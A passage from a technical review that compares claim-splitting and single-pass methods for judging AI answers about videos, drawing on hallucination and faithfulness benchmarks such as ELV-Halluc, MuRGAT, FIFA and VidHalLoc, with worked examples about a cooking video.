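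Even a good split helps little unless each part gets its own evidence. Akhter and colleagues measured this with macro-averaged F1. A model that judged each rumour whole scored 0.564. It scored 0.627 when given the smaller claims, people's verdicts on them and the marked sentences for each. When the researchers instead repeated all the articles after every claim, it scored 0.587, a gain over the whole-rumour score that could have been chance. With the marked sentences but without people's verdicts, it scored 0.549, which was worse than not splitting. A video judge that shows its verifier the same 128 frames for every claim is much like the model given the repeated articles.

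### Claims that a few clips cannot settle

The error model assumes that each claim has one deciding clip. Many claims don't, as these invented examples about the soup video show.

| Claim | What a few clips can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The cook never adds salt | The cook adding salt, which disproves the claim | Salt added at some other time |
| The cook tastes the soup exactly three times | Three separate tastings | A fourth tasting |
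| The cook adds the garlic before the tomatoes | Both additions, with their times | An earlier addition of tomatoes |
| The soup boils over because the cook turned up the heat | The change in heat and the soup boiling over | Another cause, such as a closed lid |
| The woman who serves the soup also bought the lentils | A woman in each scene | Whether they are the same person |

Claims that need several clips are harder to check, even if the judge makes no other errors, because it must find every clip. If it finds each clip independently with probability 0.6, it finds both clips for the garlic and tomatoes 36% of the time, and all three tastings 22% of the time.

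To check a claim that something never happened, the judge should search for the event itself and treat a match as a contradiction. For the salt claim, it should search for the cook adding salt. Suppose the probability that the cook added salt is 50% before the search. If the search would miss a real salting 40% of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability only to 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29%.

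To be more certain, the judge has to sweep the whole relevant period. At one frame per second, that means examining 3,600 frames of the soup video instead of the 30 in a half-minute clip. One sweep can check several claims if the judge knows in advance what to count or rule out. A register of people, like the one in Deep Video Discovery, lets the judge reuse the work of identifying people across claims, but a mistaken match can then affect every claim about that person. A causal claim needs evidence of both events and of the link between them, and sometimes the footage contains no evidence of the link.

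*AgentVidBench* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often video agents stop looking too soon, using 100 multiple-choice questions about videos of up to 27 minutes. The researchers decided beforehand which questions require a full check, including those about counts, order, first or last events, and absence. An AI judge compared each agent's recorded work with a list of the evidence needed and tagged the agent's faults.

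Deep Video Discovery's most common fault was scanning too little of the video, with 43.1 cases per 100 questions. The researchers' own agent, Video-ReAct, which chooses the time range, frame rate and resolution of each inspection, had 14.7. But Video-ReAct did much worse on evidence that requires a wide search. With half credit for partial evidence, it obtained 86% of the evidence needed to locate moments, 64% of that needed to rule things out and 45% of that needed for counts. Counting errors were its most common fault, so scanning more footage doesn't guarantee a correct count. These agents answered questions and didn't check claims, but a judge would need the same evidence to check a count.

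### True details attached to the wrong event

A false answer can also consist of details that are all in the video. Suppose the cook squeezes a lime over some fish before making the soup, and the answer is that the cook squeezed the lime into the soup. The lime, the squeezing and the soup are all in the video, but the claim is false. A verifier that checks loosely might still mark it supported based on the fish clip.

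Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ELV-Halluc*, tested whether models make this kind of mistake. They chose 200 YouTube videos, averaging about 11 minutes, that contain clearly separate events, such as the items in a news broadcast. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted a caption for each event, and people corrected the drafts. GPT-4o then made two false versions of each selected caption, one with a detail from another event in the same video and one with a detail from outside the video.

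In one example, LeBron James dribbles past Marreese Speights. The first false version replaces Speights with Shaun Livingston, who appears in the preceding event. The second replaces Speights with Kevin Durant, who does not appear in any of the video's captions.

The test has 4,800 yes-or-no questions about whether a caption is entirely correct. The researchers group these into 3,200 pairs, each with a true caption and one of its false versions, and a model has to get both right to earn credit. Random guessing would yield 25%, but many models score lower because they tend to give the same answer to both. To estimate how many failures come from attaching a real detail to the wrong event, Lu and colleagues use this ratio:

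(accuracy with outside details − accuracy with same-video details) / (1 − accuracy with same-video details)

The table gives accuracy on pairs that test visual details, such as colours and on-screen text. The last column gives the ratio for all four kinds of content in the test: visual details, objects, actions and general statements.

| Model | Detail from the same video | Detail from outside | Ratio, all content |
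|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.2% | 26.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.0% | 35.5% | 5.8% |
| InternVL3-78B | 25.0% | 31.2% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% | 58.0% | 9.8% |

Gemini drafted the captions, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable with the other models'. GPT-4o failed nearly all the pairs of both kinds, so its low ratio isn't a sign of skill. Details from the same video were harder for most models to reject, especially visual details, but the ratios suggest that misplaced details explain only a minority of failures.

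Some of the gap may also arise because a model could reject some false captions as implausible without watching the video. In an example from the supplement to the conference version of *ELV-Halluc* (2026), one false caption pairs a news item about car tariffs with footage of Donald Trump's inauguration. The other pairs it with fields of sunflowers, which is less plausible.

For four models that Lu and colleagues examined more closely, the ratio rose with the number of events but had no consistent relationship with video length. Giving models more frames usually improved accuracy but also raised the ratio. A single-pass judge that samples more frames could therefore still mix up events.

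The test doesn't involve splitting answers or searching for footage, because each model views the video once and the question states the time range. A claim-checking judge could avoid some of these mistakes by showing its verifier only the relevant event, provided the splitter keeps that event in the claim. In the fish example, "the cook squeezes a lime" is true, but "the cook squeezes a lime into the soup" is false. Adding the dish or the time to each claim takes little extra work. *EVA* (2026), a trained video agent, had a ratio of 5% on the same test, versus 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing footage.

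### Checking how the claims fit together

Claims that each name the right event can still mislead if the answer puts them in the wrong order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a text-only test of this from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini listed the events in each summary, software shuffled them, and the model wrote a new summary that presented the same events in the false order.

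One test measured the chance that a method scores a true summary above a reordered one, where guessing yields 50%. FActScore, which checks each fact separately and so loses their order, scored 50.5% with GPT-4o mini. The same model scored 64.2% when it judged the whole summary at once.

Their remedy, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and adds a check on order:

score = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

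Here E is the share of events that the source supports, D is the same share for descriptions, and α is the share of all facts that are events. O is the share of pairs of supported events that the answer puts in the right order. Suppose an answer about the soup lists four real events, the onions, garlic, tomatoes and lemon, but swaps the garlic and the tomatoes. One of the six pairs is in the wrong order, so O = 5/6 and the score is 83% instead of 100%.

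DoveScore reached 65.3%, far above FActScore but only a point above GPT-4o mini judging the whole summary. On the most subtle reorderings, it scored slightly lower than GPT-4o mini (57.9% against 58.6%). For video, clip times provide much of the information about order, so checking order can take little extra work once the judge has found the right clips.

Besides the order of claims, a judge can record that one claim depends on another, as FIFA does. It can also record that two events should involve the same person or that one event supposedly caused another. Twelve claims form 66 pairs, and checking every pair would be wasteful because an answer usually asserts only a few links. The splitter has to identify those links, and the judge then has to find evidence for each.

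A final look at the whole answer can catch links that the splitter missed. The judge could give a model the original answer, the verdicts with their clip times, and 128 frames from across the video, which adds one more viewing per answer. The claim check has already found the lemon, so the model doesn't need to find it again. But *ELV-Halluc* shows that models can confuse events when they view a whole video, so the judge should not automatically use the final look to overrule a well-supported verdict on a single claim.

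### Facts the answer leaves out

Claim checking can't detect omissions, because a missing fact never becomes a claim. Suppose the cook burns the first pot of soup, throws it away and starts again, and someone asks what went wrong in the video. An answer that describes only the second pot could contain 12 true claims, and a perfect retriever and verifier would approve all of them even though the answer doesn't address the question.

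A separate coverage check, like recall, compares the answer with a list of expected facts. Writing the list may require watching the whole video, but the judge can reuse it for every answer to the same question, and each comparison needs only text. The list should depend on the question, because a list of every visible event would lead the judge to penalise answers for being short.

An and colleagues tested the comparison step by taking records of how their own agent reached its answers and removing everything that supported one required piece of evidence. The average score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 73% of cases the AI judge lowered its rating for exactly the piece that was missing. The list of required evidence came from human-written notes, so the test doesn't show how well a model could write such a list from the video. If a model's list included 70% of the important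 facts and the judge noticed 73% of the listed facts that were missing, the coverage check would catch about half of all important omissions.

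## Agreement with human raters

A common way to test a judge is to have people score the same answers and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. Researchers usually express this as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. Pearson's correlation measures how close the paired scores come to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Kendall's is the share of pairs of answers that people and the judge put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.6 means people and the judge agree on the order of 80% of pairs.

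The main evidence on agreement with human raters comes from three studies that split text about video into claims. One looks up the footage that the answer cites, another shows the verifier a whole short clip, and the third checks each claim against several complete videos. None uses a retriever to search a long video for the clips relevant to each claim.

### Scoring citations with MuRGAT

The highest correlation comes from MuRGAT, a benchmark that Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, built to test citations. A model answers a question about a video, explains its reasoning, and cites a time and a source (pictures or sound) for each observation. Scoring the response involves three subtasks:

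- A language model decides which sentences are verifiable, meaning that they describe something a viewer could see or hear. This removes conclusions such as "so option B is wrong".
- A second model takes the verifiable sentences that have citations, replaces their pronouns and splits them into atomic facts. Each fact normally inherits its sentence's citations.
- A third model examines the cited footage and decides whether the citations together support each fact, and which of them the fact needs.

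The results go into these formulas:

coverage = verifiable sentences with a citation / all verifiable sentences

recall = facts that their citations fully support / all facts

precision = relevant citations / all citations, counting a citation once for each fact it accompanies

score = coverage × F1 of precision and recall

Suppose a response about the soup has three sentences. The first is that the cook fries two onions in butter, citing the pictures from 04:10 to 04:40. The second, with no citation, is that the garlic goes in before the tomatoes. The third is that the cook squeezes a lemon into the pot, citing the pictures from 56:24 to 56:28 and the sound at 12:05. Two of the three sentences have citations, so coverage is 2/3. Those two sentences contain three facts, about the onions, the butter and the lemon. If the fat has already melted by 04:10, the pictures don't show that it is butter,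 so recall is 2/3. The onions and the butter have one citation each and the lemon has two. The butter's citation doesn't support it and the sound at 12:05 has nothing to do with the lemon, so only two of the four citations are relevant and precision is 1/2. F1 is then 4/7, and the score is 2/3 × 4/7 = 38%, although the whole answer is true.

For the human scores, Wan and colleagues took ten questions each from WorldSense, which tests understanding of pictures and sound together, and Video-MMMU, which has many figures and graphs. Four models answered all 20 questions, producing 80 responses with 600 sentences in total. People did the three subtasks by hand, and the formulas converted their labels into a score for each response. Splitting alone took about 84 seconds per sentence, including time to settle disagreements. That is around 14 hours in total, which helps explain the small sample.

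The researchers compared their automatic pipeline with three ways of prompting Gemini 3 Pro. The first, a single-pass judge, gives one overall score from 1 to 5. The second gives separate scores for coverage, precision and recall, and the third gives those scores for each sentence. The table lists Pearson correlations with the human scores.

| Method | Coverage | Precision | Recall | Final score |
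|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Separate scores | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Separate scores for each sentence | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Full claim pipeline | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

The paper's introduction reports Pearson correlations, averaged over all steps, of 0.84 for the pipeline and 0.59 for the best alternative. But according to its appendix, these are Spearman correlations for the final score. The table gives the Pearson values, 0.86 and 0.58.

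Much of the pipeline's lead comes from coverage, which it scores without footage by deciding which sentences are verifiable and counting how many of them have citations. On precision and recall, which depend on the footage, it beats the sentence-by-sentence prompt by only 0.11 and 0.09. If the 80 responses were independent, a correlation of 0.59 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.72, so these leads could be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the responses answer only 20 questions.

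Wan and colleagues also tested different ways of splitting, again using F1, this time to measure the word overlap between each model's facts and the human-written ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.8 when splitting one sentence at a time, against 80.1 when splitting the whole response at once. For GPT-5.2 the difference was larger, 81.2 against 73.3. Gemini 3 Pro's sentence-by-sentence score fell to 79.8 without the step that makes each claim stand alone, and to 78.8 when a single prompt covered both splitting and that step. Both steps therefore bring the claims closer to the ones people wrote, but the comparison doesn't show how much they improve the final score.

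Checking claims against the footage was harder. The best verifier, Gemini 3 Pro, reached an F1 of 73.1 on 917 test judgements. The pipeline uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 72.9 and is more efficient. Human annotators agreed with one another on 86.1% of these judgements. The researchers also reviewed 50 of the pipeline's verdicts and agreed with 47, but this was a small check of their own system.

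A weak verifier can still produce scores that correlate well with human ratings, because each response's score combines about a dozen verdicts and some of the mistakes cancel out. But when a single claim decides which of two answers is better, as with the lemon and the lime, the other verdicts don't offset a mistake on that claim.

### Human scores built from the metric's own steps

MuRGAT's human scores come from the same subtasks and formulas as the pipeline's scores, with people doing the models' work. They aren't people's overall opinions of the responses. This gives the pipeline an advantage over a single-pass judge, which has to match a number that it doesn't calculate. Someone who had watched the cooking video might rate the earlier soup response 5 out of 5, since everything in it is true. A judge that gave the same rating would count as wrong, because the formula gives 38%.

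Gemini 3 Pro also drafted the atomic facts, which annotators then edited. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 for the two text subtasks, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.86 to 0.76, although GPT-5.2 was nearly as good as the Gemini models at each subtask. Gemini's role in drafting the facts may partly explain the drop, but the confidence intervals for the two versions overlap.

The researchers also chose the pipeline's models and prompts based on the same annotations they used for the final test. That usually inflates a system's score, but the effect here is probably small. A version that used Gemini 2.5 Flash throughout reached 0.83, and one that used Gemini 3 Pro throughout reached 0.88, slightly better than the chosen combination.

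A bigger limitation is that the score measures citation quality, while most video judges have to decide which answer is better. Suppose a second soup response wrongly says the fruit was a lime, gives no citation for that claim, and cites exactly the right footage for everything else. Its coverage is 2/3 and its F1 is 100%, so it scores 67%, compared with 38% for the true response. The missing citation lowers coverage, but the formula doesn't check whether the fruit was a lime.

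Better citations also did not always mean higher accuracy in the benchmark's main experiments, which used the automatic score. On Video-MMMU, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86% of questions correctly when they had to cite evidence, but Pro scored 42 for its citations and Flash scored 57. On WorldSense, Wan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash answer by writing and running small programs that gather evidence. Compared with ordinary citing, the four versions of this method raised the citation score by 9.6 points on average and lowered accuracy by 7.4 points. A developer who selected answers by this score could therefore end up with better citations but more wrong answers.

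The correlation also pools responses to different questions. The average human score ranged from 60 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on WorldSense to 6 for Qwen3-Omni-Instruct on Video-MMMU. A metric can correlate well across such a varied set by separating models that cite properly from those that don't, and hard questions from easy ones. A judge used for ranking or training has to compare answers to the same question, and the correlation doesn't show how often the pipeline would get those comparisons right.

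### FIFA and overall ratings of faithfulness

In *FIFA*, Jing, Lai and colleagues (2025) had raters score how faithful each text is to its video on a scale from 1 to 5, without following the metric's steps.

FIFA first uses GPT-4o to list the text's atomic facts about things, their attributes, the relations between them and the scene as a whole, leaving out analysis and opinion. GPT-4o also writes event-level facts, which combine details that belong together. In one example, a video shows one person in red clothes and another in a blue hat, but the description puts both on the same person. The separate facts "one person wears red clothes" and "one person wears a blue hat" are both true, so only checking the combined fact reveals the error. Lu and colleagues tested this kind of misplaced detail.

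GPT-4o then turns each fact into a yes-or-no question and records which questions depend on others. For example, "Is the dog white?" depends on "Is there a dog?" A vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answers the questions from the video. Each answer sᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and FIFA adjusts it as follows:

ŝᵢ = sᵢ × the product of sⱼ over every question j that question i depends on

The final score is the average of the adjusted values. If the verifier correctly finds that there is no lime in the soup video, a careless "yes" to "Does the cook squeeze the lime into the pot?" no longer counts. But if the verifier overlooks the lemon that is in the video, every true fact that depends on the lemon gets zero.

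The test used 60 texts that two models wrote about short clips, including captions, detailed descriptions and answers to complex questions. FIFA had a Pearson correlation of 0.58 with human ratings. The best alternative, METEOR, which compares a text's wording with a reference, had 0.46. FIFA's Spearman correlation was 0.63, against 0.50 for the best alternative, BERTScore, which compares a text with a reference using embeddings. FIFA can also rate videos that a model generates from a written prompt, and there its Pearson correlation was 0.68, against 0.58 for the best alternative.

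The alternatives didn't include a video model that rates the whole text against the clip, so the test doesn't show whether claim checking beats single-pass judging. Metrics based on shared wording are also easy to beat. *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these metrics on captions that six leading models wrote for 196 short clips. It measured how often each metric scored a caption that reviewers accepted above one they rejected. BLEU-4, a widely used metric, did so 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

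Jing and colleagues also had people check each stage of FIFA. For text about videos, 95% of the generated questions matched a fact that annotators had written, and the questions covered 95% of the annotators' facts. About 99% of the conversions from facts to questions and about 99% of the recorded dependencies were correct. The verifier answered only 80% of 714 questions correctly, and the five other models they tried scored between 68% and 80%. As in MuRGAT, the verifier was less reliable than the steps that process text.

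Removing the dependency rule lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.63 to 0.59, averaged over generated videos and text about videos. Changing the verifier had a larger effect. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered 76% of questions correctly and gave a correlation of 0.46, while the 7-billion-parameter version answered 73% correctly and gave a correlation of 0.56. This pair is an exception to Jing and colleagues' conclusion that more accurate verifiers lead to closer agreement with raters.

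One possible explanation is that correlation depends on where the mistakes fall. A verifier that wrongly rejects one fact in five in every text lowers all the scores but leaves the texts in nearly the same order. Another verifier that makes fewer mistakes, but mostly on the best texts, can change the order completely.

### Reports drawn from several videos

In *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025) collected both overall ratings and claim-by-claim human judgements of the same Wikipedia-style articles, which AI systems write from several videos about an event. The MiRAGE framework scores each article on InfoF1, which combines the precision of its claims with their recall of expected facts, and CiteF1, which does much the same for citations. Precision in both scores can be measured against the videos themselves or against text that people have written or checked.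 Using text takes fewer resources.

Three systems wrote articles on ten topics. Three raters compared each article with a human-written reference article and scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. Three annotators compared individual claims in the article and the reference, which gives an InfoF1 score with people as verifiers. Kendall's correlation between the quality ratings and these InfoF1 scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.81 across the nine pairings of a rater with an annotator, averaging 0.66. This is stronger evidence for claim-by-claim scoring than MuRGAT's 0.86, because the quality raters didn't use the metric's formula.

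But both groups worked from the reference article, so neither had to watch any footage. When five other annotators checked the claims against the videos, the resulting scores had almost no correlation with the quality ratings (0.12 on average). Martin and colleagues weren't surprised, because the quality raters hadn't judged the videos themselves.

The first automatic version agreed poorly with the human raters. The average correlation with their quality ratings was 0.20 for its score for covering expected facts and 0.28 for its score for claims supported by the videos. BERTScore, which doesn't check claims, reached 0.69. A 2026 revision of the paper tested newer verifiers, including Qwen3.5 and CLUE, which gives each claim a support score from 0 to 1. The table compares the main results, with the quality column averaged over the raters.

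| Score | Correlation with quality ratings | Correlation with people's checks against the videos |
|---|---|---|
| InfoF1 from people's checks against the reference | 0.66 | – |
| People's checks against the videos | 0.12 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Expected facts covered, using Qwen3.5 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Claims the videos support, using Qwen3.5 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Claims the videos support, using CLUE | 0.34 | 0.20 |

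Qwen3.5 matched the human version when it compared one text with another. When it checked claims against the videos, its scores agreed well with people's scores for the same task, but not with the quality ratings. CLUE's scores agreed much less with people's video checks, so whether the automatic version works can depend on the choice of verifier. These results come from only three systems, which form three pairs for each of ten topics, so reversing one pair on one topic changes a correlation by about 0.07.

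The agreement with quality ratings didn't carry over to another set of articles, which teams had submitted to the MAGMaR 2026 task. People had given each of these articles an overall score. With Qwen3.5, the average correlation with those scores was 0.05 for claims that the videos support, −0.20 for expected facts covered, and −0.33 for claims that the cited videos support.

The automatic scores agreed much more closely with human judgements on RAGTIME, a task in which systems write reports from text sources. They had correlations of 0.79 with human judgements of whether the citations support the report, and 0.78 with judgements of how much of the expected information it covers. These correlations could be higher because text is easier to check than video, or because people in RAGTIME judged the qualities the metric measures, while people in MAGMaR judged overall quality.

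### What agreement with raters can show

Human scores built from a metric's own steps can show whether models carry out those steps as people would. Such scores also have a clear target, which *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, a 2022 study of text summaries, recommends because overall ratings can reflect raters' general preferences, unrelated to the source text. But these scores can't show that the procedure is better than judging the whole answer at once, since using them as the standard assumes the procedure is right.

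Testing whether claim checking agrees with human raters more closely than single-pass judging does requires ratings from people who aren't following either method. Jing and colleagues and Martin and colleagues have such ratings but didn't test a single-pass video judge. Wan and colleagues tested one, but only against scores from their own formula. So none of the three studies shows that claim checking agrees more closely with independent raters.

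Independent raters make mistakes too. When Khedia and colleagues had the same annotators review captions in two ways, the annotators recorded camera and shot errors in 2.7% of captions when they read the overview and in 12.8% when they went through the caption one time window at a time. If the closer reading is correct, a judge that flagged exactly the captions with errors would correctly disagree with the overview readings on at least 10% of captions. An overall rating is therefore a poor standard for the small errors that claim checking is supposed to catch.

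Human ratings also depend on what raters check the facts against. *DualFact+* (2026), a study of instructional videos, had people judge facts at two levels of detail. They judged 22% of what the study calls contextual facts correct when they compared them with captions, and 60% when they compared them with the video. The higher rates weakened the rank correlation with human judgements, even though the scores themselves were closer to those judgements. When most facts are correct, most scores are close to the maximum, so small differences can change the ranking.

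A better test would have people watch the relevant footage and choose between two answers to the same question, and would then measure how often each kind of judge makes the same choice. About 320 pairs would be enough to estimate an accuracy near 70% to within five percentage points. MuRGAT's four responses to each of 20 questions already make 120 pairs, although its annotators judged citations instead of choosing the better answer. When two answers differ by a single false detail, researchers can introduce that detail themselves, as Chen and colleagues did when they tested FIFA, so that the correct choice doesn't depend on what a rater notices.

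## Tests with planted errors and known preferences on short videos

In a planted-error test, researchers change one detail of a true statement about a video and measure how often a judge can tell the two versions apart. Chen and colleagues used this method to build VidHalLoc, which comes closest to a direct comparison of claim checking and single-pass judging. It has 2,000 pairs of answers about 1,090 videos, averaging about 50 seconds each.

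### One changed detail per answer

VidHalLoc has 250 pairs of true and false answers for each of eight types of error. Five types concern things in the picture: whether something is there, what kind of thing it is, how many there are, what it looks like, and where it is relative to something else. The other three concern actions, the order of two events, and camera movement or editing. In one pair, the true answer is that people are riding horses through shallow water, and the false one is that they are leading the horses.

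AI agents made the pairs. Some extracted a fact from the video and rechecked it, others changed one detail without seeing the video, and a final agent checked both versions against the footage. One of the researchers later labelled the error types in 800 pairs independently and agreed with the original label in 98.75% of them.

Each judge accepts or rejects one answer at a time, without seeing the other. Under the prompt's strict rule for missing evidence, it must reject an answer if the evidence is insufficient. A judge gets a pair right only if it accepts the true answer and rejects the false one. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and accepting or rejecting everything would get none. The table shows some of the 15 systems that Chen and colleagues tested on 800 pairs, 100 of each type.

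| System | Method | True answers accepted | False answers rejected | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | Single pass | 98.25% | 84.63% | 83.63% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Single pass | 95.50% | 84.50% | 81.00% |
| GPT-5 | Single pass | 83.63% | 92.75% | 79.50% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | Single pass | 87.88% | 83.38% | 73.00% |
| Deep Video Discovery | Searches the video | 88.38% | 81.00% | 71.50% |
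| Gemma 4, 12B | Single pass | 55.88% | 94.88% | 52.63% |
| VideoHV-Agent | Searches the video | 80.75% | 53.13% | 39.75% |
| FIFA | Splits the answer | 44.25% | 88.88% | 34.63% |

The best single-pass judge got more than twice as many pairs right as FIFA. Qwen3-VL, a small open-weight model given only 32 frames of each video, did about as well as Deep Video Discovery.

### Why FIFA rejects so many true answers

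FIFA rejected both answers in 54.25% of pairs and accepted both in 9.63%. Its high rate of rejecting false answers is therefore due in large part to its tendency to reject answers in general.

Part of this comes from how FIFA's scores are turned into verdicts. An answer's FIFA score is the share of its facts that the video supports, and Chen and colleagues accept answers that score at least 0.8. They chose this threshold because it got the most pairs right on 100 separate items. If a true answer has four facts or fewer and the verifier wrongly rejects one of them, the score falls to 0.75 or less and FIFA rejects the answer.

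Such mistakes are common, since FIFA's verifier answered only 80% of questions correctly in Jing and colleagues' tests. If it rejected one true fact in five, independently each time, a true answer would pass 0.8³ = 51% of the time with three facts and 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time with four. True answers actually passed 44.25% of the time, which is between the two. The estimate is rough because the number of facts varies and rejecting one fact can also cancel the facts that depend on it.

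Lowering the pass mark would allow more false answers to pass. If the verifier makes no mistakes, a false answer with one planted error among four facts scores 0.75. A true answer with four facts gets the same score if one receives a mistaken "no", so no pass mark can separate the two.

FIFA does better when it only has to rank the two answers. It scored the true answer higher in about 61% of pairs, lower in 11%, and the same in 28%, which is a pairwise accuracy of 75% if ties count as half. If equal verdicts from the other systems also count as half, their pairwise accuracy is the average of the table's columns for true and false answers. That gives 91% for Gemini-3-Flash, 90% for Qwen3.6-27B and 85% for Deep Video Discovery. FIFA is still behind, but by less than on the strict score.

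Judges that don't split answers can over-reject too. Gemma 4, which judges in a single pass, accepted only 55.88% of true answers. The wording of a prompt can also cause over-rejection, as *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) shows for a small verifier. A vision model captions a frame without seeing the claim, and a language model with three billion parameters decides whether the caption supports the claim. With a strict prompt, the language model rejected all 40 test claims, including one that mentioned a squirrel where the caption had "squirrel character", but it rejected none with a prompt that tolerated paraphrase. Testing the strict prompt only on false claims would not have revealed this problem.

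### Actions, order and camera movement

Errors about events were harder to catch than errors about things. On average, the 15 systems got 54.5% of pairs right for the five types of error about things and 35.0% for errors about actions, order and camera work. The next table gives the figures for five systems, calculated from the overall scores and differences that Chen and colleagues report.

| System | Things in the picture | Actions, order and camera |
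|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 93.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 89.4% | 67.0% |
| Deep Video Discovery | 85.2% | 48.7% |
| VideoHV-Agent | 45.6% | 30.0% |
| FIFA | 42.4% | 21.7% |

FIFA got 31% of pairs right for actions, 21% for order and 13% for camera work. It rejected false answers about events at least as well as false answers about things, but it accepted only 29% of true answers about events, compared with 54% of those about things. It also gave both answers the same score in about half the pairs on order and camera work. By Chen and colleagues' classification, FIFA's facts cover existence, attributes, spatial relations and actions, but not order or camera work. Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness with order in FActScore.

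Gemini-3-Flash tends to make the opposite mistake, accepting false answers. It accepted true answers about events as often as true answers about things, but it rejected false answers about events far less often than false answers about things. It accepted both versions of the answer about the horses, while FIFA, GPT-5 and Deep Video Discovery got that pair right. All 15 systems failed on another pair, about a shot in which the camera pans right from a goat pen towards a boy. The false answer describes the camera as zooming in. Gemini-3-Flash accepted both answers, and FIFA and Deep Video Discovery rejected both. The movement happens within four seconds, so a judge that samples one frame per second gets about four frames of it.

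Older planted-error tests can miss these weaknesses. *VC-Inspector* (2025) reports strong results for a judge trained on captions with factual errors, but one of its tests, ActivityNet-FOIL, changes exactly one object in each false caption. A judge could do well on that test and still fail to detect that two events are in the wrong order.

### Different models and little to search for

VidHalLoc is good evidence that a strong model can judge single details of a short video in one pass. It is much weaker evidence against claim splitting, because the systems it compares also use different models. FIFA runs on Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GPT-4o, and both agents run on GPT-4o. These two models are older than Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, and Chen and colleagues didn't test either older model as a single-pass judge.

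Accuracy among the single-pass judges varied widely by model, from 2.13% of pairs right for LLaVA-NeXT-Video to 83.63% for Gemini-3-Flash. Owl-Con, an older single-pass judge trained to decide whether a video supports a statement, scored 33.13%, almost the same as FIFA's claim checking.

Gemini, GPT-5 and FIFA sampled one frame per second, Deep Video Discovery sampled two, and most of the open-weight models received 32 frames per video. In a 50-second video, 32 frames are about 1.6 seconds apart, so even the sparsest sampling would include frames from a four-second action such as squeezing a lemon.

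Short videos leave little for a search to find. Chen and colleagues ran Deep Video Discovery with ten-second clips, which divide a 50-second video into five. Its Clip Search tool returns 16 clips by default, so one search could return the whole video. FIFA doesn't search, and the agents aren't designed to split answers into claims, so none of the 15 systems is a judge that does both.

There is also little to split, because most answers in VidHalLoc are a single sentence about one fact. On short videos with short answers, the extra steps add chances for error and bring little benefit. A developer with a strong video model who needs to check details like these should start with single-pass judging.

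A fair test of claim checking would give one model the same pairs of answers in four ways:

- the whole answer, with frames from across the video;
- each claim separately, with those same frames;
- the whole answer, with footage that a retriever found for it;
- each claim separately, with footage that a retriever found for that claim.

The retriever and uniform sampling should supply the same total number of frames, and the researchers should tune each pass mark in the same way. Comparing the first two conditions would isolate the effect of splitting answers into claims, and the other two would show what search adds with and without splitting. The answers should also be longer, with one planted error among many true claims. Chen and colleagues recommend varying one factor at a time, but this comparison appears neither in their work nor in the studies of agreement with human raters.

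### VideoJudge and answers of graded quality

Preference benchmarks use pairs in which one answer is better overall, not just in one detail. The main ones for video have tested only single-pass judges, so they don't show whether claim checking would do better.

Waheed and colleagues made their own pairs to train and test VideoJudge, a judge with versions of three and seven billion parameters. One model wrote four worse versions of a good answer, meant to deserve ratings from 4 down to 1. A second model rated each version, and the first model revised any whose rating differed from the intended one. This produced over 100,000 training examples without human labels. Two test sets made the same way use videos that average 18 and 108 seconds.

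The larger VideoJudge picked the better answer in 96% to 99% of pairs from these test sets, depending on the setup. The test pairs were probably easier because they came from the same process as the training pairs. On VideoAutoArena, a separate benchmark based on human preferences, VideoJudge scored 85% to 87%, while the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 90%.

The 2025 version of the paper claims that VideoJudge outperforms larger judges on three of four benchmarks. The ICLR 2026 abstract claims only that it "outperforms or is on par with" them. The softer wording fits the results better, because on the set of 108-second videos, VideoJudge's Spearman correlation with the intended ratings was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

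Waheed and colleagues also tested Qwen3 language models as judges that never see the video and instead read a description written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. On the 108-second videos, the best of them reached a correlation of 0.66, well below Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 0.76. Waheed and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the video.

The results for smaller models are less clear. On a set of LongVideoBench videos averaging 56 seconds, a text-only model with four billion parameters rated the correct answer above a wrong one 67% of the time. The figure was 57% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which saw the frames, and 66% for the larger VideoJudge. A description from a strong model can therefore be more useful than a weak model's own viewing. But the strong model costs money to run, and a description written before the judge sees the answer may leave out the detail that matters.

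Longer reasoning generally didn't help either. When the four-billion-parameter text model reasoned at length before scoring, its correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.68 on the 18-second videos and from 0.58 to 0.51 on the 108-second ones. Waheed and colleagues tried this only with text-only models of up to four billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about large judges that see the video. It doesn't cover judges that can use extra reasoning to look for more footage.

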